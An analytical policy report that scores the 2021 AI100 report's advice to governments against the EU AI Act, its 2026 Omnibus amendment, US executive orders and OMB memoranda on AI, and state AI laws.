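# The 2021 AI100 report's advice to governments, scored against the EU AI Act, US executive orders and the AI safety institutes

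## What did the 2021 panel tell governments, and how can it be scored?

The One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100) is a Stanford University project in which a new panel of experts assesses AI every five years. It began in 2014 and is meant to run for at least a century. It followed the model of a smaller study in 2008–09, for which Eric Horvitz, then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, brought researchers together to discuss where the field was going. Panels reported in 2016, 2021 and November 2026.

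AI100 published its second report, *Gathering Strength, Gathering Storms* (2021), on 16 September 2021, according to *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100)* (2021), a notice on the AI research news site AIhub. Michael Littman, a computer scientist at Brown University, chaired the 17-person panel that wrote it. The panel's members came from computer science, engineering, law, political science, policy, sociology and economics. They wrote for the public, industry, AI researchers and governments at every level, and hoped to help governments "better plan for AI in governance".

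Most of the report answers twelve "standing questions", which the organisers chose so that later panels could answer them again and readers could compare the answers. Standing Question 7 (SQ7) is *How should governments act to ensure AI is developed and used responsibly?* AI100's answer covers law and regulation, public research money, international cooperation, autonomous weapons, putting ethical principles into practice, and ways of regulating that can keep pace with the technology.

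In the PDF of the full report, the same chapter has a different heading, "What are governments doing to ensure that AI is developed and used responsibly?" It describes most of the text better, because much of the chapter lists what governments and others had already done. Over 60 countries had started national AI initiatives since 2016, 24 had passed permissive laws on self-driving vehicles, and only Belgium had a law on autonomous weapons. Companies, governments and others had published at least 117 documents of AI principles between 2015 and 2020. The advice is scattered among these lists, often in single sentences, so anyone who wants to check it against events has to extract it first.

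### The nine claims

The 2021 report makes nine claims that are specific enough to be worth checking. Two are expectations about how regulation would develop, and seven are advice. The quoted words in the table are the panel's, and the last column rates how firmly the panel committed to each claim.

| Claim | In the panel's words | Backing |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Slow rules (expectation): governments make rules more slowly than AI changes, and codified rules are hard to alter | "AI moves quickly and governments move slowly" | Firm |
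| 2. Cross-industry rules (expectation): these could bring consistency, but 2021 was too soon for informed policy | "still too early to formulate an informed policy" | Hedged on the benefit, firm on the timing |
| 3. Enforceable oversight (advice): principles need enforcement behind them, and people need recourse | Principles alone are "of limited utility" | Fairly firm |
| 4. Risk-based rules and impact assessments (advice) | "also relevant to new AI-based technologies and capabilities" | Weak |
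| 5. Regulatory science (advice): more agencies should take it up | "should be evangelized more widely, adopted by other agencies" | Firm |
| 6. Experiments, testing and third-party certification (advice) | "can meaningfully support more effective governance and policy design" | Moderate |
| 7. Public money (advice): for AI research, regulation and school education | Governments "need to invest more significantly" | Firmest |
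| 8. International coordination (advice) | "could help ease tensions" | Weak |
| 9. Private regulators (advice): a look at companies doing the regulating | Among ideas that "merit further consideration" | Weakest |

Several of these are narrower, or odder, than a one-line version suggests.

AI100's slow-rules claim covers two separate problems: making policy takes time, and rules are inflexible once codified. A government could take years to pass a law and then amend it within months, which would support the first part of the claim and count against the second. The panel also expected AI to keep straining existing regulatory systems.

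The cross-industry claim comes from a passage about the United States, where the Department of Transportation handles self-driving cars and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) handles medical uses. The panel was discussing common rules on "more specific issues, such as data use", which are much narrower than a single law for all of AI. A broad law like the EU AI Act is therefore relevant to the claim but not quite what the panel had in mind. The "too early" half is also hard to test, because a legislature can always pass a law early, and the question is whether the law was well informed. The best available sign is probably whether lawmakers soon had to rework it because they had missed something important.

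The panel's advice on enforceable oversight targeted corporate statements of principle, which the panel called laudable but of little use unless they fit with oversight and accountability applied by governments. Its call for due process and recourse (a way for a person to challenge a decision made with AI) is less direct. The panel reported human rights scholars' case for a rights-based approach and added that such arguments point to a need for recourse.

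Risk-based regulation puts the heaviest duties on the most dangerous activities and lighter ones on the rest. An impact assessment is a written study of whom a system could harm and how, made before the system goes into use. The panel compared it to the environmental studies that precede big engineering projects. The panel hardly recommended these two ideas, though they are probably what a reader in 2026 would most expect to find in the chapter, given what the EU went on to do. The panel called them "relevant" and noted that researchers, professional bodies and governments had begun work on assessments.

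The 2021 AI100 report explicitly uses "should" in recommending regulatory science, the research and testing that give regulators the tools and evidence they need. The panel cited the FDA as an agency already spending heavily on it. Regulatory science could, for example, help settle whether an AI system counts as a device, an aid or a replacement for a worker, which affects which oversight applies.

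The panel's main example of experiments and testing was a Federal Aviation Administration programme in which drone test sites send data and incident reports directly to the people writing the airspace rules. The panel also mentioned simulations for trying out tax policies. It gave third-party certification one sentence, noting only that some efforts "have emerged".

The panel's most strongly worded advice was on public spending. It wanted governments to spend more on AI research and regulation, and to support school education standards. As baselines, it gave about $1.5 billion of unclassified US government spending on AI research and development in 2020, and an estimated $9.4 billion by the Chinese government in 2018. This advice is among the easiest to satisfy because the panel named no amount, so any increase would technically count. Scoring it therefore also requires checking whether regulation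 and schools received money.

The panel wrote that international oversight of some kind "is essential" for social media platforms. For AI in general, it wrote only that some international coordination could ease the tensions of a race for dominance, so saying that the panel called this coordination essential would overstate its advice.

The idea of private regulators, companies that governments would hire to do the regulating, came from a paper by Jack Clark and Gillian Hadfield. Hadfield sat on the panel, which may be why the report includes the idea.

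Of the seven pieces of advice, only those on regulatory science and public money use a plain "should" or "need to". Some of the hedging surely comes from how the report was written. In the full report's acknowledgments, AI100 thanked Peter Stone, who chaired the committee overseeing the study, for negotiating solutions to the "not-uncommon differences of opinion" among contributors. Seventeen people can agree that something is "relevant" much more easily than they can agree that governments should do it. Hits and misses on weakly backed advice therefore count for less in the scoring than those on firm advice.

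### Rules for scoring

Forecasters usually measure accuracy with something like the Brier score. The forecaster gives a probability *p* that an event will happen by some date, and the outcome *o* is 1 if it does and 0 if it does not. The score is (*p* − *o*)², averaged over many forecasts, and lower is better. A forecast of 90% scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it does not. A forecaster who gives every event a 50% chance scores 0.25.

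None of this works on SQ7, because none of the nine claims has a probability or a date. The chapter contains one dated forecast, that the share of the world's population using social media would rise from about 48% in 2020 to over 56% by 2025. But the panel took that figure from a statistics company, gave it no probability, and was not making a point about what governments would do.

The scoring therefore relies on judgement, with reasons given. Each expectation gets a foresight score: borne out, partly borne out, not borne out, or too vague to score. Two further questions determine how much credit a "borne out" score deserves.

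- Could the claim have failed? If it is hard to describe a plausible 2026 in which the claim would have been wrong, being right shows little.
- Was it already on the public record? The European Commission had published its draft AI Act in April 2021, five months before the report, and a footnote in SQ7 links to it. Repeating what a published draft contains takes no foresight, though the draft could still have died in the legislature.

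The chapter shows what happens when the first question isn't asked. AI100 listed several projections from an Obama-era government report and declared them "since borne out", including that AI would become more sophisticated and widespread, that industry would invest more in it, and that demand for AI expertise would rise. These did come true, but they had no numbers attached, and by the mid-2010s it would have been strange to doubt any of them.

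Each piece of advice instead gets a score of adopted, partly adopted or not adopted. The scores are based on the EU AI Act, the US executive orders on AI from 2023 on, and the AI safety institutes, which the UK and US governments set up to test advanced models. "Partly adopted" means that a measure covers only part of the advice or is voluntary for companies. A note beside each score records whether the measure had taken effect and whether it was still in place in December 2026, because a new president can revoke an earlier one's orders.

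An adoption score measures whether governments did what the panel advised, not whether the advice was good or whether the report influenced them. Governments sometimes adopt bad advice or ignore good advice, and finding out whether a measure worked takes evidence about its effects. In the preface to the full report, AI100 described its 2016 report as "known to have influenced discussions on governmental advisory boards", but didn't name a board. To show that SQ7 caused a particular rule, one would want something like a drafting memo or a hearing transcript that cites it. In most cases a common source is the more likely explanation, because the panel was passing on ideas already in circulation (its footnote on impact assessments cites a framework from 2018), and the officials who later wrote the rules could have read the same literature.

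One reasonable objection to this exercise is that it treats a survey chapter as a set of forecasts and demands, which its authors did not quite intend. This is partly true, which is why the table grades firmness. But checking the advice still seems fair, because the web version has "How should governments act" at the top and governments were one of the four stated audiences. Another objection is that whoever picks the nine claims already knows how things turned out, and a different reader might have picked, for example, the line on social media oversight and reached a different tally. That is a real weakness, and the main protection against it is that readers can compare the claims with the original wording.

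The yardsticks are also narrow. The panel addressed governments everywhere, but these three instruments belong to the EU, the US and the UK. Even there, a government could pay for school lessons on AI from its ordinary education budget, and no AI law, executive order or safety institute would show it. If a yardstick could not have recorded a policy, its absence should count as "unknown" rather than "not adopted".

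### A worked example: military AI

One sentence outside the nine claims shows how the rules work. After discussing autonomous weapons, AI100 wrote that a wider role for AI in the world's armed forces "appears inevitable", and gave training, logistics and surveillance as examples.

Later events confirmed this. According to Smith (2026), in *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream*, one of the 2026 panel's main findings is that military AI has become "a transformative force in active conflicts". That goes further than the 2021 sentence, whose three examples are all somewhat removed from combat.

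The sentence still earns little credit. It has no date or threshold, so one more army buying a logistics program would have satisfied it, and it could have failed only if the world's militaries had stopped adopting AI altogether. It also described something already well under way. According to the same section of the chapter, dozens of countries had for decades run defensive weapons that can pick and engage targets on their own. A version worth real credit might have been "by the end of 2026, at least two countries at war with each other will both be using AI to select targets, 70% likely", which could have been wrong and could have been given a Brier score.

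Also, none of the three yardsticks measures how much armies use AI, and the EU AI Act exempts military systems outright. So the sentence gets "borne out, little credit" and isn't counted in the tally.

After making this prediction, the panel wrote that governments would need to work hard to have the "technical expertise and capacity" to apply safety and reliability standards. This is the chapter's most direct call for technical skill inside government, but it covers only military uses.

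### What the chapter leaves out

Scoring sentences has a blind spot, which is that it cannot grade what nobody wrote. Much of the AI policy that governments made after 2021 rests on four ideas that are missing from SQ7:

- general-purpose AI models, meaning models that can do many kinds of task and go into many products, as a thing to regulate in their own right;
- thresholds of computing power, so that extra duties apply once a developer has used more than a set amount of computation to train a model;
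- testing of a model for dangerous abilities before its release;
- a state body with the staff and the access to evaluate models itself.

The chapter comes close to some of these. Impact assessments happen before a system is used, but they study an application and the people it affects, and need not test the underlying model. The panel mentioned a European proposal for national supervisory bodies, which would oversee the use of AI but not necessarily examine models. The panel's example of drone test sites is perhaps closest in spirit, since regulators there learn from trials before writing the rules.

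The panel knew about large language models. In the chapter on technical progress, AI100's *What are the most important advances in AI?*, it discussed GPT-3, which OpenAI had released in 2020, and wrote that several models of this kind could produce text "often indistinguishable from human-generated text", including computer code. It also thought they lacked deep understanding of what they processed, "fundamentally limiting their utility in many sensitive applications", which gave it less reason to want special rules for them. Elsewhere in the full report, AI100 suggested that the recent dominance of deep learning, the method behind all these models, "may be coming to an end".

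The panel also treated access to computing power as a problem of fairness between universities and companies. It cited a study in which researchers had trained nearly 4,800 language models at an estimated cost of $103,000 to $350,000, and judged such sums out of reach for most academics. It suggested sharing models more widely, and gave OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 in 2019 as an example. The panel used that release to make a point about access, but OpenAI had staged it because of worries about misuse, which made it an early case of a developer holding back a general-purpose model on safety grounds.

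The 2021 panel has a fair defence for not foreseeing ChatGPT, which arrived fourteen months after its report. Constantin (2026), in *Stanford AI100 report*, quotes Michael Wooldridge, the Oxford professor who chaired the 2026 panel, as saying that powerful general-purpose tools have gone since 2021 "from being a point of speculation to an everyday reality". The 2026 panel also held that few people had predicted where AI would be within five years. The defence is weaker for the omission of GPT-3 from the chapter for governments, because the model was already on sale to developers and the panel had described what it could do. The omission doesn't make any of the nine claims false, so it has to be recorded separately from the scores, as a mark against the panel's foresight.

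## How well does the EU AI Act match what the panel expected and advised?

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021. AI100 called the EU the most active government body in proposing concrete rules, but its chapter discusses a different April document, a Coordinated Plan on AI, "a step toward building a legal framework". The chapter links to the full draft of that framework only in a footnote.

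The link led to most of what people now associate with the Act. The European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), an official summary of the proposal, describes three tiers. The Commission wanted to ban uses with an unacceptable risk, such as social scoring by governments. High-risk uses, such as exam scoring and border control, would have to meet requirements on data, documentation, human oversight and accuracy. Spam filters and video games would face no new rules. The draft also provided for national supervisory authorities, a public database of high-risk systems, and regulatory sandboxes, in which a firm tries out a product under a regulator's supervision. According to the European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum* to the draft, high-risk systems would go through a conformity assessment (a check that a product meets the legal requirements) before sale.

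The panel therefore gets no foresight credit for risk tiers, sandboxes or government enforcement. The Commission's draft did not require organisations to assess how the systems they use affect people's rights. It also gave affected people no right to complain or to get an explanation, and had no rules aimed at general-purpose models. The European Parliament and the Council, where the member states' governments sit, added all of these during the negotiations. The panel had pointed towards impact assessments and recourse but, like the Commission, had missed general-purpose models.

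### The Act as adopted

The final text, Regulation 2024/1689, keeps the tiers. Article 5 bans a short list of practices, including harmful manipulation, social scoring and most emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. Lighter transparency duties apply to a wider set of systems. Chatbots must tell users they are dealing with AI, and deepfakes must be labelled (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026).

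The high-risk tier has the heaviest duties. Suppose a bank buys an AI system to score loan applicants, a use on the Act's main high-risk list (Annex III). The developer has to manage the system's risks, check the training data, write technical documentation and make human oversight possible. The developer then assesses its own compliance and registers the system. Before first using the system, the bank has to assess in writing whom the system could harm and send the results to a national authority. A rejected applicant can ask what part the AI played in the decision.

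The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, because a model that can do many things has no single use to classify. Every developer of such a model must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also run tests that include simulated attacks, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

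Article 51 presumes that a model has systemic risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps) to train it. The amount of computation is a rough proxy for danger, but a developer can measure it before anyone knows what the model can do. OpenAI trained GPT-3, the language model that the panel discussed, with about 3 × 10²³ operations, roughly a thirtieth of the threshold. A developer can argue that a model above the threshold is safe, and the Commission can designate a model below it as having systemic risk.

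### What applies in December 2026

Much of the Act has no effect yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, which amends the Act, entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). That was six days before the duties for the Annex III list were due to start. The table compares the original timetable, most of which is in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 113*, with the amended timetable in the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

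| Duty | Original date | Date after the Omnibus | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original bans | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged | Applies; enforcement began 2 August 2026 |
| Bans on "nudification" apps and on AI that makes child sexual abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 | Applies |
| General-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged | Applies; fines possible since 2 August 2026 |
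| Chatbot notices and deepfake labels | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged | Applies |
| Machine-readable marks on AI content | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 for systems already on sale | Applies |
| National sandboxes | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 | Not yet due |
| High-risk uses in Annex III, including impact assessments | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | Does not apply |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | Does not apply |

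As an exception to the general-purpose row, developers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until 2027 to comply, according to Agence Europe's *AI Act obligations officially enter into force in EU*.

### Enforceable oversight

The panel wanted government enforcement behind companies' principles, and the EU's approach to general-purpose models comes close to that. Developers can choose whether to sign the code of practice the Commission published in July 2025, but the duties underlying it are legally binding. The AI Office, which enforces the rules on these models for the Commission, can now demand documents, get access to a model to evaluate it, and order a developer to reduce a risk. It can also impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Wilson Sonsini, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). Article 99 sets the maximum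 for the banned practices at €35 million or 7 percent of turnover.

The Omnibus extended the AI Office's supervision to most systems whose developer also built the underlying model, including the best-known chatbots. For these systems, the Office can inspect a company's premises, make its promises legally binding and charge it daily penalties until it complies.

So far the Office prefers talking to companies over using its formal powers. The European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* calls technical compliance dialogues "a first tool of choice" and keeps the formal powers for cases where dialogue is not enough. Four months is too short to tell whether companies take the threat of fines seriously. There are some signs of compliance, mostly from the companies' own accounts. According to Axios' *Europe's AI Act gets real* (2026), OpenAI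 was publishing summaries of its training data, and Anthropic planned a tool for detecting its watermarked text.

Individuals have weaker recourse. Anyone with grounds to think that a company has broken the Act can complain to a national market surveillance authority, as Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* explains, and the AI Office has its own online complaint tool. The right to an explanation is narrower. Under the European Commission's *Article 86*, it covers decisions that an organisation makes using the output of an Annex III system, if they have legal or similarly serious effects on a person who considers them harmful. That person can get "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI's role and of the main elements of the decision, but Article 86 does not entitle them to a new decision. Scholars writing for AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, argue that the right may have little practical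 effect, partly because the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, already has an equivalent.

Timing is also a problem. Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026, the date given in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86*, and the Omnibus did not change that date. But the right covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk do not apply until December 2027. A court could decide that being listed in Annex III is enough. Until one does, a rejected loan applicant is probably better off using the GDPR.

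The score for enforceable oversight is *adopted*. The enforcement part is in effect for the Act's bans and its rules on models and transparency. The recourse part is law, but most of it will not apply until the high-risk rules do.

### Risk-based rules and impact assessments

The Act is a very clear case of risk-based regulation. Its impact assessment also matches the panel's description well. According to the European Commission's *Article 27*, before an organisation first uses a system, it must describe how and how often it will use the system, which groups of people could be affected, what specific harms they face, who will oversee the system, and what happens if things go wrong, including how people can complain. It then notifies the authority of the results, but does not need the authority's approval.

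The duty covers only some of the organisations that use AI for purposes on the high-risk list. It applies to public bodies, to private providers of public services, and to companies that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. The European Commission's *Recital 96* gives education, healthcare, social services and housing as examples of public services. An ordinary private employer that screens job applicants with AI does not have to write an assessment, even though hiring is on the list. Operators of critical infrastructure are also exempt. The law article *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU's AI Act* argues that Article 27 sets only a minimum for public-sector users, so member states may be able to go further.

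The panel had only called such frameworks "relevant", so this is enough for a rating of *adopted*, with the note that the high-risk duties and the assessments have not taken effect. The bans, which are the top tier of the same scheme, have taken effect. Although the idea was not its own, the panel deserves a little more credit for the assessments than for the tiers, because the Commission's draft included the tiers but not the assessments.

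### Experiments, testing and certification

Each member state must set up at least one AI sandbox, alone or jointly with others. The Omnibus delayed the deadline by a year, to 2 August 2027. It also allowed the AI Office to run an EU-level sandbox and extended the rules on real-world testing to more kinds of product. One official aim of the sandboxes is "evidence-based regulatory learning", which makes them partly similar to the American drone test sites that the panel praised. But the drone programme was collecting evidence for rules that officials had yet to write. A sandbox under the AI Act mainly helps a firm comply with existing rules, though what officials learn could feed into later guidance or amendments.

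The Act requires outside certification much less often than the term "conformity assessment" suggests. The European Commission's *Article 43* leaves the assessment to the developer in seven of the eight areas listed in Annex III, including education, employment, credit and policing. In the eighth, biometrics, which includes remote face recognition, the Act can require assessment by a notified body (an independent assessor that a national authority has approved). However, a developer that fully applies official technical standards can choose to assess its own biometric system. AI in products such as medical devices goes through the assessment required by the product's own law, which often involves an outside assessor.

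The score is *partly adopted*, because self-assessment by the seller is not third-party certification, and most of the adopted part has not started yet. The defence of self-assessment is that few assessors had experience with AI, so compulsory outside checks would have produced queues. Article 43 lets the Commission extend outside assessment to the other seven areas later, taking into account how well self-assessment works and whether assessors have the capacity.

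### Are codified rules slow and hard to change?

The main dates for the AI Act, with those up to July 2024 from European Sources Online, are:

- 21 April 2021: the Commission proposes the Act.
- 6 December 2022: the Council adopts its position, six days after OpenAI releases ChatGPT.
- 14 June 2023: Parliament adopts its position.
- 9 December 2023: the two reach an informal agreement.
- 12 July 2024: the EU publishes the Act, which enters into force on 1 August.
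- 19 November 2025: the Commission proposes the Omnibus.
- 27 July 2026: the Omnibus enters into force.

The Act took more than three years to become law, and the duties for Annex III systems will start more than six and a half years after the proposal. The panel was right that making policy takes time, but that was a very safe claim. The GDPR had taken over four years from proposal to adoption, longer than the AI Act did.

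The delay had one good effect. If Parliament and the Council had finished in eighteen months, before ChatGPT's release, the Act would probably have had weaker rules for general-purpose models, or none.

The AI100 report's expectation that codified rules would be inflexible was less accurate. The EU amended the Act five days before its second anniversary, and the amendment took about eight months from proposal to entry into force. The Act also has built-in ways to change. For example, the Commission can adjust the computing threshold for systemic risk by a delegated act, which takes effect unless Parliament or the Council objects within three months (they can extend this to six).

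The amendment's largest effect was to postpone duties that had not started, which is limited evidence of flexibility because postponing a rule is much easier than redesigning one. The nudification ban is better evidence. Parliament and the Council justified it by the spread of nudification apps since the Act's adoption, and it began to apply about a year after the Commission proposed the amending law. The amendment also went beyond changing dates by giving the AI Office new inspection powers.

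The European Parliament and Council defended the delay by saying that technical standards, guidance and national authorities were all late, and that starting on time would have raised costs without good reason. This is fairly persuasive, because without standards a developer knows that its system must be accurate and robust but has no agreed way to show it. Developers of biometric systems could not have used self-assessment at all, because it depends on standards or similar official specifications.

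Opponents can answer that governments and the Commission were responsible for much of the lateness. Article 6 required the Commission to publish guidelines on which systems count as high-risk by February 2026, and at the end of July they were still a draft. Meanwhile, people whom AI systems assess for jobs, loans or asylum go without the new protections. The delay will also have effects after December 2027, because the high-risk rules generally exempt systems already on the market by then unless their design changes significantly. A developer that sells its first copy in November 2027 can keep selling the same design without meeting the new requirements. Public authorities' systems lose this exemption in August 2030.

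Some delay was probably unavoidable by the summer of 2026, but such a long one is harder to defend, and the same argument could return in 2027 if the standards are late again. The episode is mixed evidence for the panel's claim. Legislators could change the law, but they needed a full legislative procedure, mainly to move some dates, and finished with less than a week to spare. The foresight score is *partly borne out*. The panel was right about speed, where it could hardly have been wrong, and mostly wrong about rigidity, at least for this law.

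### Was 2021 too early for cross-industry rules?

The panel thought it was too early for an informed cross-industry policy, but the Commission was already publicly pursuing a cross-industry law. In a May 2021 blog post, the British government's Responsible Technology Adoption Unit described the draft as "cross-sectoral". The EU had also applied the GDPR, a cross-industry law on data use, since 2018. Data use was the panel's own example, and the panel mentions the GDPR earlier in the same chapter.

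The Act mostly makes rules consistent between countries, although Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) records that Italy passed a national AI law in September 2025 to complement it. The panel's subject was consistency between industries, which the Omnibus reduced. To avoid overlapping rules, it moved AI in machinery to what Parliament and the Council called "a sectoral approach", under which the machinery law will contain its own AI requirements. By August 2027, the Commission must also identify cases where other product laws already protect people equally well, so that it can limit the AI Act's duties there. These changes bring the EU a little closer to the American agency-by-agency arrangement that the panel described.

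Lawmakers had to rework the 2021 draft before adopting it. They added a chapter on general-purpose models and replaced the definition of AI, which relied on a list of programming techniques even though the Commission had called it "future-proof". The changes after adoption were smaller. Besides adding the nudification ban, the Omnibus clarified which product parts count as safety components and softened a duty to train staff in using AI. The tiers, the sandboxes and the national authorities have remained since the 2021 draft.

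A law that kept to the April 2021 draft would have been reasonably well informed on most subjects but uninformed about general-purpose models, which turned out to matter most. The score is *partly borne out*. The panel earns some credit because it could easily have been wrong, but it never said what information was missing.

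## Did US executive orders follow the panel's advice, and did the results last?

A US president can sign an executive order in an afternoon, whereas the EU took more than three years to turn its draft AI Act into law. Ballotpedia's *Executive Order* describes these orders as written directives to executive branch officials that cite the president's legal authority for giving them. On 29 September 2026, for example, President Trump signed one replacing the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", according to The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). Agencies have to follow that order, but it doesn't bind anyone else.

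An executive order cannot by itself appropriate money or override a state's law. It applies to private companies only where Congress has already given the president or an agency some power over them. Orders are fast to make and easy to change, so they avoid both problems in the panel's claim about slow rules, but the next president can revoke them just as quickly.

### Order 14110

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, on 30 October 2023. It takes up 36 pages in the Federal Register and mostly assigns tasks to agencies.

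Its best-known part required any company training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations to tell the Commerce Department about the training, how it protected the model from theft, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do harmful things. That threshold is ten times the EU's and roughly 300 times the computation used to train GPT-3. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was only 10²³. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report.

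The legal basis for the reporting requirement was the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government demand information from industry for national defence. Companies only had to report, so they could send in alarming test results and still release the model. The White House said in January 2024 that developers had started reporting. In September the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have made the reports quarterly, but it had not finalised the rule when Biden left office.

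The other tasks went to agencies by subject. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had to write guidelines for red-teaming and a generative AI companion to its voluntary risk management framework. The health department had to set up a safety programme for AI in healthcare, the Labor Department had to write principles for employers, and the National Science Foundation had to pilot a scheme to share computing power with researchers. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the president's budget office, had to write rules for the government's own use of AI. After a year, the White House reported that agencies had finished more than a hundred tasks on time. This is fairly strong evidence against the claim that governments move slowly, although many of the tasks ended in a report or voluntary guidance.

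### The revocation, and what survived it

President Trump revoked Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The order had lasted less than fifteen months. Its revocation is one item in a long list in Order 14148, according to a note in Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119*.

Order 14148 gave no reason specific to AI. Order 14179, issued three days later, described earlier AI policies as barriers to American innovation and called for AI systems "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas". Republicans and some industry groups had also argued since 2023 that Biden had stretched a law about defence supplies to oversee a commercial technology.

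Critics of the revocation replied that the reporting duty was light, that it applied to a few very rich companies, and that without it the government would know less about the most capable models. They seem right about the burden, since no publicly known model had been trained with more than 10²⁶ operations when Biden signed the order, and a report costs little compared with a training run of that size. The objection to the legal basis is harder to dismiss, because Congress had never voted on whether the Defense Production Act should be used this way.

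Revoking an order does not automatically undo what agencies did under it. Section 5 of Order 14179 (Federal Register, 2025) directed three presidential advisers to review everything done under Order 14110, so that agencies could suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with the new policy. It also gave the OMB sixty days to revise its memoranda.

The reporting duty ended. NIST's guidance for generative AI, which had always been voluntary, stayed available. The shared computing pilot continued, and so did the institute for testing models, under a new name. The rules on the government's own use of AI came back in edited form.

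Much of what survived did not depend on the order alone. The AI in Government Act of 2020 requires the OMB to give agencies guidance on AI and to keep updating it, so a president can rewrite the guidance but cannot lawfully eliminate it. A 2022 law also requires agencies to list their uses of AI.

An order can also survive a change of party. In December 2020 Trump signed an order on trustworthy AI in government, and Biden left it in place for four years. But Trump revoked Biden's order of 14 January 2025 on AI data centres just six months after Biden left office. Orders seem to last when the next president agrees with them or would have to do much the same under a statute.

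### Impact assessments inside the government

The two OMB memoranda come closest to the panel's advice on risk-based rules and impact assessments. Both put extra duties on the government's riskier uses of AI and require a written assessment before those uses begin. The OMB issued M-24-10 in March 2024 under Biden and replaced it with M-25-21 in April 2025 under Trump.

| | M-24-10 (2024) | M-25-21 (2025) |
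|---|---|---|
| Uses covered | "Rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" AI | One category, "high-impact" AI |
| Contents of the assessment | Purpose and benefit, risks, quality of the data | Purpose and benefit, quality of the data, effects on privacy and civil rights, cost, a schedule for reassessment, and a named official's acceptance of the risk |
| Independent review inside the agency | Required | Required |
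| Separate duty to look for and reduce algorithmic discrimination | Yes | No |
| Telling people that AI contributed to a decision against them | Yes | No |
| Human review or appeal | Yes, with an opt-out where practicable | Yes, where appropriate, with no opt-out |
| Deadline | December 2024 | April 2026 |

The assessment survived almost intact, and in some ways the later version requires more. The Trump administration mostly removed protections for the people affected. Removing the duty to notify them probably matters most, because someone who doesn't know that an algorithm helped to refuse their benefits has little reason to appeal. The new deadline also gave agencies sixteen more months.

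Even so, American agencies had to have assessments in place about twenty months before the EU's equivalent duty starts in December 2027. The American duty is weaker in other respects, because agencies can grant themselves waivers, the memoranda exempt national security systems, and citizens cannot sue to enforce an OMB memorandum.

Neither memorandum applies to private companies, so neither requires a bank or an employer to carry out an assessment. The adoption score is *partly adopted*, and the measure was still in place in December 2026. As with the EU, the panel gets only a little credit for the match.

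### Does the US still regulate product by product?

The panel described the US as regulating AI "as distinct products and applications", with different agencies in charge of each, and five years later this is still mostly accurate. Congress has passed no general AI law. It considered broad privacy bills in 2022 and 2024 that would have set common rules on data use, but passed neither.

General-purpose models don't fit this arrangement, because no product agency is responsible for them. Some states have begun to regulate them instead. The law firm Pillsbury notes that California and New York have passed laws on frontier models, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* adds that Illinois passed a bill of its own in 2026. Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, as the legislature passed it in 2024, would have required companies in many industries to assess the impact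 of high-risk systems and to let people appeal against decisions. That is about as close as any American law has come to the panel's advice on assessments and recourse.

The Trump administration has tried to stop such laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed moratorium on state AI rules. On 11 December the president signed Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). The order set up a Justice Department task force to sue states, directed the Commerce Department to identify burdensome state laws, put some of those states' federal broadband money at risk, and called for a bill that would override state rules. The Justice Department has since joined a lawsuit by the AI company xAI against Colorado's law, according to Pillsbury.

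The main objection in the order is that companies face a patchwork of fifty different state regimes. The panel also thought cross-industry rules could bring consistency, though across industries rather than states. The administration has so far worked harder at removing state rules than at writing national ones.

For the US, the panel's foresight on cross-industry rules is scored *partly borne out*, but the panel deserves little credit. It thought it was "too early" for such rules, which implied that the US should wait, and the US did. But a deadlocked Congress would have passed none however well informed it was, and without a cross-industry law nobody can check whether one would have made things more consistent.

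### Voluntary access to frontier models

On 2 June 2026, President Trump returned to the subject of Biden's reporting duty by signing Order 14409, which allows voluntary federal vetting. PBS's *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026) reported that he had postponed signing a similar order less than two weeks earlier because he worried it could weaken America's technological lead.

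The text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets up a process with several steps:

1. Agencies develop a classified set of tests for a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks.
2. The director of the National Security Agency decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".
3. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is building qualifies.
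4. If so, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days.
5. The developer and the government together choose "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, who get the model early to strengthen their defences.

The order sets the 30 days "before they plan to release such models to other trusted partners", although news reports usually describe them as coming before public release. The government therefore gets access before the partners do, and the public may have to wait longer. The new order's threshold is arguably better than the one in Biden's Order 14110, because it is based on what a model can do, while Biden's used computation as a stand-in for danger. But the new order covers only cyber abilities, and Biden's also covered biological risks.

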